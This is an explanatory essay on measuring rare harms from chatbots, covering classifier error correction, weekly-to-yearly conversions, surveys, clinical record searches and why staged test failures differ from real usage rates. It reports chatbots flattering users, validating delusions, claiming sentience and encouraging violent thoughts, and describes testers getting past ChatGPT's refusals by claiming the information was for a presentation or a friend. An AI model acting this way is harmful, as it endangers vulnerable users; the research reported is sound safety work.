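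The correction's accuracy also depends on the labelled examples used to measure the classifier's errors. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction when those examples resemble the target data and are numerous enough, and warns against treating a perfect score on a small sample as certain. The judge in the Ash study caught all six cases, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

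Error rates measured for one model may not hold for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to test questions and corrected both scores with the same error rates. In one subject, the LLM judge graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and the corrected comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Similarly, a company that measured its classifier's error rates on conversations with last year's chatbot and reused them for this year's could report a fall in harm when harm had risen. Measuring the error rates again for each model avoids this problem but takes more work.

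Finally, the correction treats human labels as the truth, but people disagree about difficult cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) compared labels from human raters and a language model on conversations from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The human raters' agreement score on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.08. The researchers advise using their tool only for broad statistics or to select conversations for people to read.

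### How Anthropic checked its classifiers

Anthropic published more about its classifiers' accuracy than OpenAI did. Sharma and colleagues had one person grade 50 conversations on the same seven scales that Claude Opus 4.5 used, which gave 350 pairs of grades. The two grades matched in 260 pairs (74%), were one level apart in 77, and were further apart in 13. The paper's main text combines the first two groups and reports that over 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of the human's.

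Being within one level of the human's grade is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that graded every conversation "mild" would meet it whenever the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate".

A grading error of one level can also greatly change a rare-harm rate. According to the chart in Anthropic's post, moderate potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations and severe potential in 1 in 1,300. In the sample of 1.5 million, that is about 6,100 moderate and 1,100 severe conversations. If a tenth of the moderate cases, about 610, were wrongly graded severe, they would make up over half of the severe rate. Each of those errors would still count as agreement within one level. The opposite error would have a much smaller effect because there are far fewer severe cases. Grading a tenth of them as moderate would remove only about 110 from the severe count.

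The validation can't show how often Opus made such mistakes. The 50 conversations were all in English and came from those that users had rated, and the researchers included extra conversations that a classifier had graded severe. This sample is useful for testing whether Opus recognises severe cases, but it contains far too few ordinary conversations to measure how often Opus wrongly grades one as severe.

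False alarms of this kind would still be worrying conversations. In a moderate case, for instance, Claude might have supported a questionable belief without enough caution. If half of the cases rated severe were really moderate, fewer of them would involve Claude confirming a delusion.

The researchers also tested the screening step, in which the smaller model Haiku discards irrelevant conversations, by running Haiku and Opus on 5,000 rated conversations. Haiku kept 88% of those in which Opus found anything moderate or severe, which the paper describes as almost 90%. If Haiku lost the same share of severe belief cases in the main sample, the rate would rise from 0.076% to about 0.086%. False alarms could change the rate much more. The test compared Haiku with Opus and not with people, so it could not detect cases that both models missed.

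Screening probably also prevents some false alarms, though the researchers did not measure this. Opus graded only the 110,233 conversations that Haiku kept, and it gave about 1% of them a severe grade for distorted beliefs. For false alarms to make up half of the published rate, Opus would have had to give that grade wrongly to about 1 in 200 of the conversations it graded.

The scale for treating Claude as an authority produced some false alarms. It was meant to find users who submit to Claude, for example by calling it "Master", but it also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". This reversal was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations that the researchers sorted by the role Claude played. They warn that their method gives a broad picture, not a high-precision measurement.

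### What a confidence interval leaves out

For severe potential for distorted beliefs, a 95% confidence interval based on the sample size runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. The interval is narrow because the sample is very large, but it accounts only for random sampling error, not classifier mistakes. If 610 of the severe grades were wrong, the true rate would be about 0.035%, far below the interval.

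Lee and colleagues provide a formula for an interval that also allows for uncertainty about the classifier's error rates. Suppose the researchers in the worked example estimated specificity from 5,000 unaffected users, five of whom the classifier wrongly flagged, and sensitivity from 200 true cases, of which it caught 180. An interval that allowed only for sampling would put the corrected rate between 0.12% and 0.18%. The simplest version of Lee and colleagues' formula gives 0.05% to 0.25%.

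Almost all of the interval's extra width comes from the five false alarms, since chance could easily have produced two or nine. Studying 100 million users instead of 100,000 would barely narrow it. To narrow it substantially, the researchers would have to check more of the classifier's decisions by hand.

### From weeks to years

The yearly rate depends on how often the same people show signs of suicidal planning again, which OpenAI's post does not include. If the same 0.15% of users show signs every week, the yearly rate is also 0.15%. If a different 0.15% do so each week, it is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. For a fixed group of 800 million users, that is between 1.2 million and 62 million people.

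The position within the range depends on how many weeks an affected person is counted:

yearly share = 52 × weekly share / average number of weeks per affected user

If affected users struggle for an average of 4 weeks a year, about 2% of users are affected each year. If the average is 10 weeks, the figure is about 0.8%. Some people have a single terrible week and others struggle for months, so neither end of the range is realistic.

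Even this calculation assumes that the same people use the product all year. Suppose the same 1.2 million people show signs every week while other users come and go, so that 1.6 billion people use ChatGPT at some point in the year. The yearly share is then 0.075%, half the weekly share.

False alarms accumulate over time too. If a classifier wrongly flags a random 0.1% of unaffected users each week, it will flag about 5% of them at least once in a year. If a company counts everyone its classifier has ever flagged, most of the people counted could be false alarms.

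### From messages and conversations to users

Conversations are easier to add up across days than people, because each conversation happens only once. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and the same rates as Claude. It would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs, or about 28 million a year. The share would stay at 0.076%, but nobody can say how many people those conversations would involve.

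Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 conversations in a week, and 10 of the 10,000 conversations are cases, a rate of 0.1%. The share of users affected is 0.1% if all 10 cases belong to one person and 1% if they belong to 10 different people. If Claude's users also had 10 conversations each, its rate of 0.076% of conversations would mean that between 0.076% and 0.76% of users were affected that week.

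Some people use chatbots far more than others, so the share of users affected can be lower than the share of conversations that are cases. If 999 people have one conversation each and one person has 1,001, of which 10 are cases, then 0.5% of conversations are cases but only 0.1% of users are affected. A random sample of conversations also overrepresents heavy users, because someone with 50 conversations is 50 times as likely to supply any given one as someone with a single conversation.

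Repeat cases also make a confidence interval too narrow, because the usual calculation treats each conversation as independent. If the 1,100 severe conversations in Anthropic's sample came from only 110 people with 10 each, the interval should be about three times as wide.

The classifier's error rates must also use the same unit as the reported rate. Suppose a classifier reads each message separately, wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and counts a user as a case after one flag. A user who sends 23 messages a week, roughly the ChatGPT average, then has a 0.23% chance of a false alarm that week, which is more than OpenAI's rate for suicidal planning. A specificity of 99.99% for messages becomes about 99.8% for users. For the same reason, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a wrong answer if the flagged rate is for users but the sensitivity and specificity are for messages. OpenAI's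 footnote describes its trade-off in terms of conversations, while the rates in the post are for users and messages.

The most reliable way to get a rate for users is to measure it directly. Dobi and colleagues suggest that Pinterest could draw a random sample of users, then examine a sample of what each of them saw. A chatbot company could do the same with its users' conversations over a month or a year, which would also show how often the same people return in distress. Anthropic has called for user-level research, but this requires linking each person's conversations, and the privacy restrictions on its December study limited the researchers to single transcripts.

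## What surveys, clinical records and case reports add

Even if OpenAI's 0.15% figure is accurate, it does not show whether suicidal planning is more common among ChatGPT users than among other people. The company's logs contain nothing about people who don't use ChatGPT, and little about what happens to users after they close it. National surveys, hospital records and reports from people who say a chatbot harmed them provide some of this missing information.

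### Whether 0.15% a week is high or low

In 2025, more than 60,000 people answered the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks about suicidal thoughts and behaviour over the past year. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the survey, published these results:

| In the past year | Adults | Adolescents aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Had serious thoughts of suicide | 5.3% (13.9 million) | 10.3% (2.6 million) |
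| Made a suicide plan | 1.8% (4.9 million) | 5.1% (1.3 million) |
| Attempted suicide | 0.9% (2.3 million) | 2.9% (738,000) |

The closest match to OpenAI's "potential suicidal planning or intent" is the row for plans. The adult figure of 1.8% is twelve times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the survey covers a year and OpenAI's estimate covers a week, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT users are at unusually low risk. The two rates would match if the average affected user showed signs in about 4.3 weeks of the year. A lower average would put ChatGPT users above the US rate, and a higher one would put them below it. Without that average, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how ChatGPT users compare with US adults.

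The survey also counts people who had a suicide plan, while OpenAI counts people who typed something about one. If ChatGPT's users resemble US adults, and people who make a suicide plan have it in mind for ten weeks of the year, about 0.35% of users would have a plan in any given week. A rate of 0.15% would then mean that roughly four in ten of them had told ChatGPT explicitly. If they had the plan in mind for only five weeks, the share would be nearly nine in ten. That is hard to believe, so either the users would have to be at higher risk than US adults or the 0.15% would have to include many false alarms.

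Finally, American rates may not apply to ChatGPT's users, who live all over the world. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* puts deaths by suicide at more than 720,000 a year, and suggests that for each adult who dies, more than 20 others may attempt it. At 20 per death, about 14 million people would attempt suicide each year, or roughly 0.25% of the world's adults. The US survey's rate of attempts is more than three times as high. Americans may attempt suicide more often, or the WHO's ratio, which is only a minimum, may be far too low. Age also matters, because American adolescents report suicide plans at nearly three times the adult rate and OpenAI's post doesn't give its users' ages.

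A common estimate is that 1 in 250 people has a psychotic disorder at any one time, and that between 1 in 3,800 and 1 in 5,000 people develop one for the first time each year. At those rates, a group of 800 million people would include about 3.2 million with a psychotic disorder, and 3,000 to 4,000 would have a first episode in any given week. OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, or about 560,000 users, is between those two counts.

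The 0.07% can't be the share of users whom ChatGPT has newly made psychotic. If it were, first episodes among users would be more than a hundred times as common as usual, and hospitals would have noticed. The figure is also well below the share of people living with a psychotic disorder, as expected, since many of them are well, don't use ChatGPT or don't tell it what they believe. That comparison is loose because OpenAI's category also includes mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, adds that the figure does not distinguish psychosis in general from delusions associated with chatbot use.

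### Ordinary distress or reliance on a chatbot

These rates may mirror distress in the population. OpenAI favours this reading, writing that emotional distress is "universally present in human societies" and that a growing user base will bring some of it into ChatGPT. An email provider with 800 million users would also have many suicidal users. Survey data from SAMHSA are partly consistent with this reading. The shares of American adolescents and young adults who reported suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts all fell between 2021 and 2025, as chatbots spread. This is evidence against chatbots having caused a large rise in those age groups, but it can't rule out a small rise, or a larger one offset by other changes.

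The rates can also be read as showing that people at risk rely on a chatbot. People don't normally disclose suicidal plans to other online services, such as their email provider. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that many Americans feel their struggles would burden others, and that a free, nonjudgmental chatbot that is always available has an obvious appeal.

First-hand accounts support her explanation. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written testimony from 53 US adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. They described having no access to a professional or fearing they would burden someone they knew. The researchers, several of whom work at Microsoft, recruited them through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America. The study helps explain why people turn to AI in a crisis, but it can't show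 what share of people in crisis do so, because only those who had done so could take part.

ChatGPT's users may be no more suicidal than anyone else, and some of them may also tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else. A survey could test the second possibility by asking people who had made a suicide plan whether they told a chatbot, and whom else they told. If most had also told a friend or a doctor, the 0.15% figure would be less worrying than if most had told only ChatGPT.

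### Collections of cases

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them, has an online form for reporting such harm. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses submitted through this form between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 185 reports. People described their own experience in 95 of them, and a relative, partner, friend or someone else described it in the other 90.

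Pairs of clinicians read each report and judged that 102 of the 185 (55%) described delusions. In about half of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, and grandiose beliefs outnumbered persecutory ones 58 to 35. Many reports described serious consequences, including social isolation (57%), the breakdown of a relationship (33%) and the loss of a job (17%). Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide.

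These are percentages of reports, so they don't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users. People filled in the form because they believed a chatbot had caused harm, and the version for relatives and friends listed psychosis and delusions among the harms they could tick. The small number of reports doesn't show that such harm is rare either, since most affected people have probably never heard of the form.

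The percentages are uncertain even as descriptions of the 185 cases. Before a third rater settled disagreements, the clinicians' agreement score for whether a report described delusions was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Isolation was far more common in the second-hand reports, perhaps because families notice it more readily or because their form asked about it directly. Reports may also leave out things that happened.

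The reports give some clues about causes. Where people gave a date, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025. OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and flatter them, and ChatGPT also gained a memory across chats that month. But chatbot use was growing anyway, and a form that opened in August 2025 would naturally attract recent cases. About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early warning, and say that they are not an estimate of prevalence or evidence of causation. (Two of them have OpenAI funding for other research.)

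Reports like these depend on memory, whereas chat logs record what the person and the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some answered a call for volunteers, some came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others after investigating their stories. Because the project supplied cases to both studies, adding the 19 to the 185 might count some people twice.

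Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages in these logs. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to go on for much longer when the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

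None of these is a rare-harm rate either. The denominator is messages from 19 people whom the researchers chose because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The logs average about 20,000 messages per person, so they can reveal a great deal about how a delusion develops. But without logs from heavy users who stayed well, we can't tell whether their conversations differ. Chatbots may flatter everyone who talks to them for months, with only a few people becoming deluded.

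A clinical case report can add a diagnosis and a medical history. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In the excerpts from his chats, the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The doctors diagnosed a drug-induced manic episode. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion that has another cause. Someone who saw only the chats might have blamed the delusions entirely on the chatbot.

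### Searches of clinical records

Unlike these collections, hospital records cover a known number of patients. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University searched more than 10 million notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, with the misspellings suggested by ChatGPT.

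The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six involved suicidality or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively for their mental health, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

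The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, which is by coincidence the same as OpenAI's weekly rate for signs of psychosis or mania. The Danish figure covers psychiatric patients over nearly three years, includes problems other than psychosis, and counts only cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to the illness.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering records from 215,712 patients between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, which left 73. Of these, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis, 28 had delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot without any apparent effect on their illness.

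The 28 patients with worsened psychosis are 0.013% of the total. This is about a fifth of the Danish rate, but much of the gap comes from the definition of a case. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions lowers the Danish rate to 0.02%.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Stating the units clearly would have prevented this mistake. Their figure is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in ordinary use. They counted psychosis that a chatbot had apparently made worse, and OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania whatever the cause, so the numbers could be close even if one were badly wrong.

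The Vanderbilt study is more informative about who the patients were. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than in either of the other groups. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. People in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable, though doctors may also be more likely to ask about a patient's recent activities during a first episode.

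Both searches probably missed many cases. They counted a patient only if staff asked about chatbots or the patient mentioned one, and staff then wrote it down. The Danish search would also have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. Neither search included people who never sought care, and there may be many of them. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) reports that only 50.3% of such adults in the United States had received treatment in the past year.

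Growing awareness can make a trend in clinical records misleading. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in notes that mention potentially harmful chatbot use. Harm may have increased, but more patients were also using chatbots, and staff may have become more likely to write about them. Østergaard still thinks the evidence is strong enough to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. A doctor can reasonably give that warning without knowing how common the harm is.

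### Surveys that try to count AI-related psychosis

A survey can reach people who never saw a doctor. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes the results of a 2025 survey in which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant family, co-workers and the reader's 100 closest friends. Readers agreed to take the survey before they knew its subject, so an interest in AI psychosis could not have drawn them to it.

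Of the 4,156 people who responded, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases between them. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 people in their circle:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

To check the method, he also asked how many people in the same circle had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied that 0.3% had a twin and 1.2% were Michaels, against known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%, which suggests that 150 is about the right size for the circle. But the estimate could still be too low, because people usually know whether a friend is called Michael but may not know that he discusses prophecies with a chatbot. It could also be too high if people remember a dramatic case in someone who isn't among their 100 closest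 friends.

False alarms are a problem here just as they are for classifiers. If only 1 respondent in 200 wrongly answered yes, those answers would make up almost a third of all the yeses. Alexander could check some of this, because 66 of the descriptions were clear enough to classify. Six of them did not seem to involve psychosis at all. He divided the other 60 into four groups:

| What the respondent described | Cases |
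|---|---|
| A psychotic illness before using AI | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but major risk factors such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and odd beliefs but not clear psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and apparently full psychosis | 6 |

The last group is a tenth of the 60, so Alexander estimated that full psychosis in people with no known risk factors affects about 1 in 100,000 people a year. With only six cases, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 250,000. "No known risk factors" also means only that the respondent didn't mention any, and a friend may not know about someone's drug use or family history.

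Alexander offered his result as an order-of-magnitude estimate when he knew of no other. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's much higher figure of 7 in 10,000 users a week, because he counted only people whose friends linked their psychosis to AI. His readers are not typical of the public, though he points out that their friends and relatives are probably more typical.

In other surveys, people answer questions about themselves. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, set out to test whether psychosis risk is associated with how often and why people use AI. If people at higher risk used chatbots more, a survey that measures risk and use at the same time could not show whether the chatbots had raised their risk or people already at risk were drawn to them.

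### Sam Altman's estimate of 1,500 deaths a week

In September 2025, seven weeks before OpenAI published its rates, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a much starker number in an interview with Tucker Carlson. Asked what worried him, Altman said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He concluded that, "assuming this is right", about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still kill themselves. He added, "They probably talked about it. We probably didn't save their lives."

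The calculation is a single multiplication:

15,000 deaths a week × 10% = 1,500 deaths a week among ChatGPT users

The first number is slightly high. WHO's *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* (2026) gives 727,000 deaths for 2021, about 14,000 a week. (Fortune (2025) also cited the WHO's yearly total alongside Altman's estimate.) The second number is about right, since 800 million weekly users are roughly a tenth of the world's population. Correcting the first number lowers the estimate to about 1,400 a week.

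The multiplication also assumes that people who die by suicide are as likely as anyone else to use ChatGPT, which could be wrong in either direction. According to IASP's *World Suicide Prevention Day Facts Figures 2025* (2025), 56% of suicides occur before the age of 50. The other 44% occur among older people, who make up only about a quarter of the world's population and tend to use chatbots less, so the true number could be lower. But high-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people and 27% of its suicides, so if ChatGPT is more popular there, the true number could be higher. People in despair may also use chatbots more than others do, or may stop using them as they withdraw from their usual activities.

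Altman's claim that these people "probably talked about it" does not follow from the multiplication. The 1,500 would include someone who only asked ChatGPT for a recipe in the week they died. If users who die were no more likely than other users to show explicit signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI's 0.15% would imply that only about two of the 1,500 did so in a given week. The real number is surely higher, because people about to kill themselves are much more likely than others to write about it. But it could be 50 or 1,000, and finding out would require checking the chat histories of people who have died.

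The estimate also doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect on suicide. It starts from the world's suicide rate and assumes that a tenth of the people who die are ChatGPT users, so the same method would give 1,500 deaths a week for any product that a tenth of the world uses. The estimate would be the same whether ChatGPT had talked thousands of people out of suicide that week or encouraged some of those who died.

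## Why test failure rates are not usage rates

Companies and watchdog groups use staged tests to measure how well a chatbot answers people in distress, because counts of those people don't show this. Readers can easily mistake a test's failure rate for the share of real conversations that go wrong. These failure rates are often 10% or more, far higher than the rare-harm rates from chat logs.

### How OpenAI built its tests

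OpenAI runs staged tests before it releases a model, partly because real conversations about suicide or psychosis are too rare to rely on alone. It selects conversations that are likely to draw a bad reply and has the model answer them. A second language model then grades the answers against OpenAI's rules. The company wants some answers to fail, because a test that every model passes cannot show whether the next model is better.

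According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Failure rates on these tests are therefore a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use.

In October 2025, OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, on three tests of more than 1,000 conversations each. It also estimated how much less often the newer version gave inadequate replies in real traffic.

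| Subject of the test | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, August version | October version | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in inadequate replies in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI warned that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, so the 27% does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled almost three-quarters of real conversations about psychosis that August.

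Building a test from cases that a model has failed can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two equally good chatbots each fail 10 of the same 1,000 prompts, with no overlap. On a test made up of the first chatbot's 10 failures, the first scores 0% and the second scores 100%. This effect may have contributed to OpenAI's results. Of the 13 categories in the addendum, the two with newly created tests, mental health and emotional reliance, improved by 65 and 47 percentage points. None of the other 11 improved by more than 13 points. But OpenAI had also worked hard on those two subjects, and the lower failure rates in real traffic suggest that much of the improvement was genuine.

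Even for one model and one subject, the failure rate depends on the prompts. The October version's failure rate was 9% on the suicide and self-harm test in OpenAI's post. In the addendum, its failure rate was about 7% on a test about self-harm intent and 11% on a test about self-harm instructions. OpenAI put the failure rate of its latest models below 5% on a set of difficult long conversations.

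### From test failures to bad replies in use

The number of bad replies that people receive depends on two things:

rate of bad replies in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model fails when it does

The table applies this to an invented chatbot that receives 1 billion messages a day. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Situation | How often it arises | How often the model fails | Bad replies a day |
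|---|---|---|---|
| A user describes a suicide plan | 1 in 10,000 messages | 10% | 10,000 |
| A user asks about a medicine | 1 in 100 messages | 0.5% | 50,000 |
| A user tries an elaborate trick to get dangerous instructions | 1 in 10 million messages | 40% | 40 |

The trick has by far the highest failure rate but produces the fewest bad replies. Questions about medicines produce the most, although the model answers 99.5% of them well. Frequency alone is also misleading, because messages about suicide plans are a hundred times rarer than questions about medicines but lead to a fifth as many bad replies. The formula doesn't account for severity either, and one bad reply to a suicidal person may matter more than many vague answers about cough syrup.

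The second factor has to be the failure rate in the situation as it arises in real use, where hard and easy cases are mixed. Suppose a model fails 9% of the time on cases as hard as those in a test, and 0.5% of the time on easier ones. If 5% of real messages about suicide are that hard, the overall failure rate is:

0.05 × 9% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 0.9%

If half of them are that hard, the failure rate is about 4.8%. A test score doesn't measure what share are that hard. The rate could also exceed 9%, because real users may raise problems that the test doesn't include.

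Multiplying OpenAI's 9% failure rate by its count of 1.2 million users gives 108,000, but this is not the number of people ChatGPT fails each week. The 9% comes from hard cases, which are not typical. It is also a rate for replies, and each user may receive many of them. In the hypothetical case with a 0.9% failure rate, someone who received 30 such replies would have about a 24% chance of at least one bad one, if failures were independent. More than 9% of users could therefore have received a bad reply, even though far fewer than 9% of replies were bad.

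OpenAI estimated that failures had fallen by 65%, so it must have some measure of how often its models fail in real traffic. If it published that rate, the multiplication would be unnecessary.

### How one news outlet read the scores

Three days after OpenAI's post, ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported that the company trains its tools to direct people to crisis helplines but "admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time". The 9% comes from the 91% score on the suicide and self-harm test, so it applies to conversations that OpenAI picked for their difficulty. Because the story opens with the 1.2 million figure, a reader could easily take 9% of that and get a mistaken total of 108,000.

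ABC7 also changed what the 9% measures. Even within the test, 9% is not the share of replies without a helpline, because OpenAI graded replies on several safety conditions. A reply could include a helpline number and still fail on another condition.

OpenAI's layout made it easier to mistake the test score for a rate in real use. OpenAI warns about error rates well before it gives the scores, in a section on measuring rare events. When it gives the psychosis score, it reminds readers that the test is deliberately hard. When it gives the suicide score, it calls the conversations "challenging" but does not repeat the warning. The suicide score is also in the same list as the 0.15% estimate for real users.

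A slightly longer sentence would have been accurate: "On a test made up of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 9% of the new model's replies fell short of OpenAI's standards."

### Researchers posing as 13-year-olds

Outside groups run staged tests too. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group. Its researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. They then repeated their questions and classed more than half of the 1,200 responses as dangerous.

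The chatbot usually began with a warning and often mentioned a crisis line, but then gave detailed, personalised plans. When it refused, the researchers could get round the refusal by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. It offered further information unprompted nearly half the time.

This is strong evidence that the safeguards of the time were weak. If a simple excuse can get past a refusal, a determined teenager could do it, however few teenagers try. But "more than half" is a share of the answers to questions the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often real 13-year-olds ask such questions or what share of their conversations turn dangerous. O'Brien and Ortutay acknowledge this when they write that the stakes are high "even if only a small subset" of users talk to ChatGPT in this way.

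### Two publications about teenagers on one day

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and protections for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. On 7 October, parents could read two very different descriptions of it, one based on OpenAI's usage records and the other on staged tests.

*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, gives the main results of OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and under 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI's own post, *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, presents the findings as "early progress", alongside a new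 tool for planning college applications.

A low average can hide heavy use by a few people. Suppose that on one day 985 of 1,000 teenagers use ChatGPT for 11 minutes and the other 15 use it for four hours. The average is 14.4 minutes, but the 15 account for a quarter of the total time. The Reuters story doesn't give a period for the 2%, so it could be the share of teenagers who have such a session in a typical week or the share who have ever had one. The result for break reminders is hard to interpret without knowing how many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway.

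Time spent is also a poor measure of safety, since a teenager can describe a suicide plan in two minutes. None of these figures measures how often that happens or how ChatGPT replies.

The staged tests came from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the non-profit's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts. The testers ran them in July and early August, and again after the launch on the same kinds of accounts. Using the same prompts both times makes the comparison fairer, though OpenAI could have changed other parts of ChatGPT in between.

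After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made. It scored below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five most severe harms. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and none triggered an alert. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay and, as Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids*, generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm.

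The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. That rating is a judgement about whether the protections are good enough, and it doesn't measure how likely a teenager is to come to harm. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" in 2025, but the change could reflect tougher tests or standards as well as a different product.

Headlines about the assessment varied too. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) kept close to the findings. The full headline of KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards* adds that a watchdog group "Finds Most Don't Work". "Most" refers to the number of safeguards, but a parent might think ChatGPT fails in most conversations.

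### OpenAI's objection and the reply

OpenAI said the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. Linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours, and the company said most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and that none of them had produced a timely alert. The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

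If OpenAI is right about the timing, the test measured how alerts work in the first few hours after accounts are linked. Most linked accounts have been linked for longer than that, so the result would be weak evidence about alerts in ordinary use. It would still matter to a mother who links the accounts because she is worried about her son that evening. If Common Sense Media is right, the problem is more serious, because a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time may not trigger an alert even on an account that has been linked for weeks. The institute could settle the point by publishing when each account was linked and when it was tested.

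The sample of accounts is also small. Even if none of the 13 properly linked accounts produced an alert, the system could still send one in about a fifth of such cases, which would be a poor result for a safeguard but not a complete failure.

The timing objection doesn't apply to the missed referrals, which are about what ChatGPT tells the teenager. OpenAI responded to that finding that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. That is a count from real use, while the finding is a failure rate from a test, and both can be correct. Suppose ChatGPT showed a hotline in 800 of 1,000 teenage crises one month and in 1,000 of 1,400 the next. It would have shown the hotline 25% more often, but the share of crises in which it didn't would have risen from 20% to 29%.

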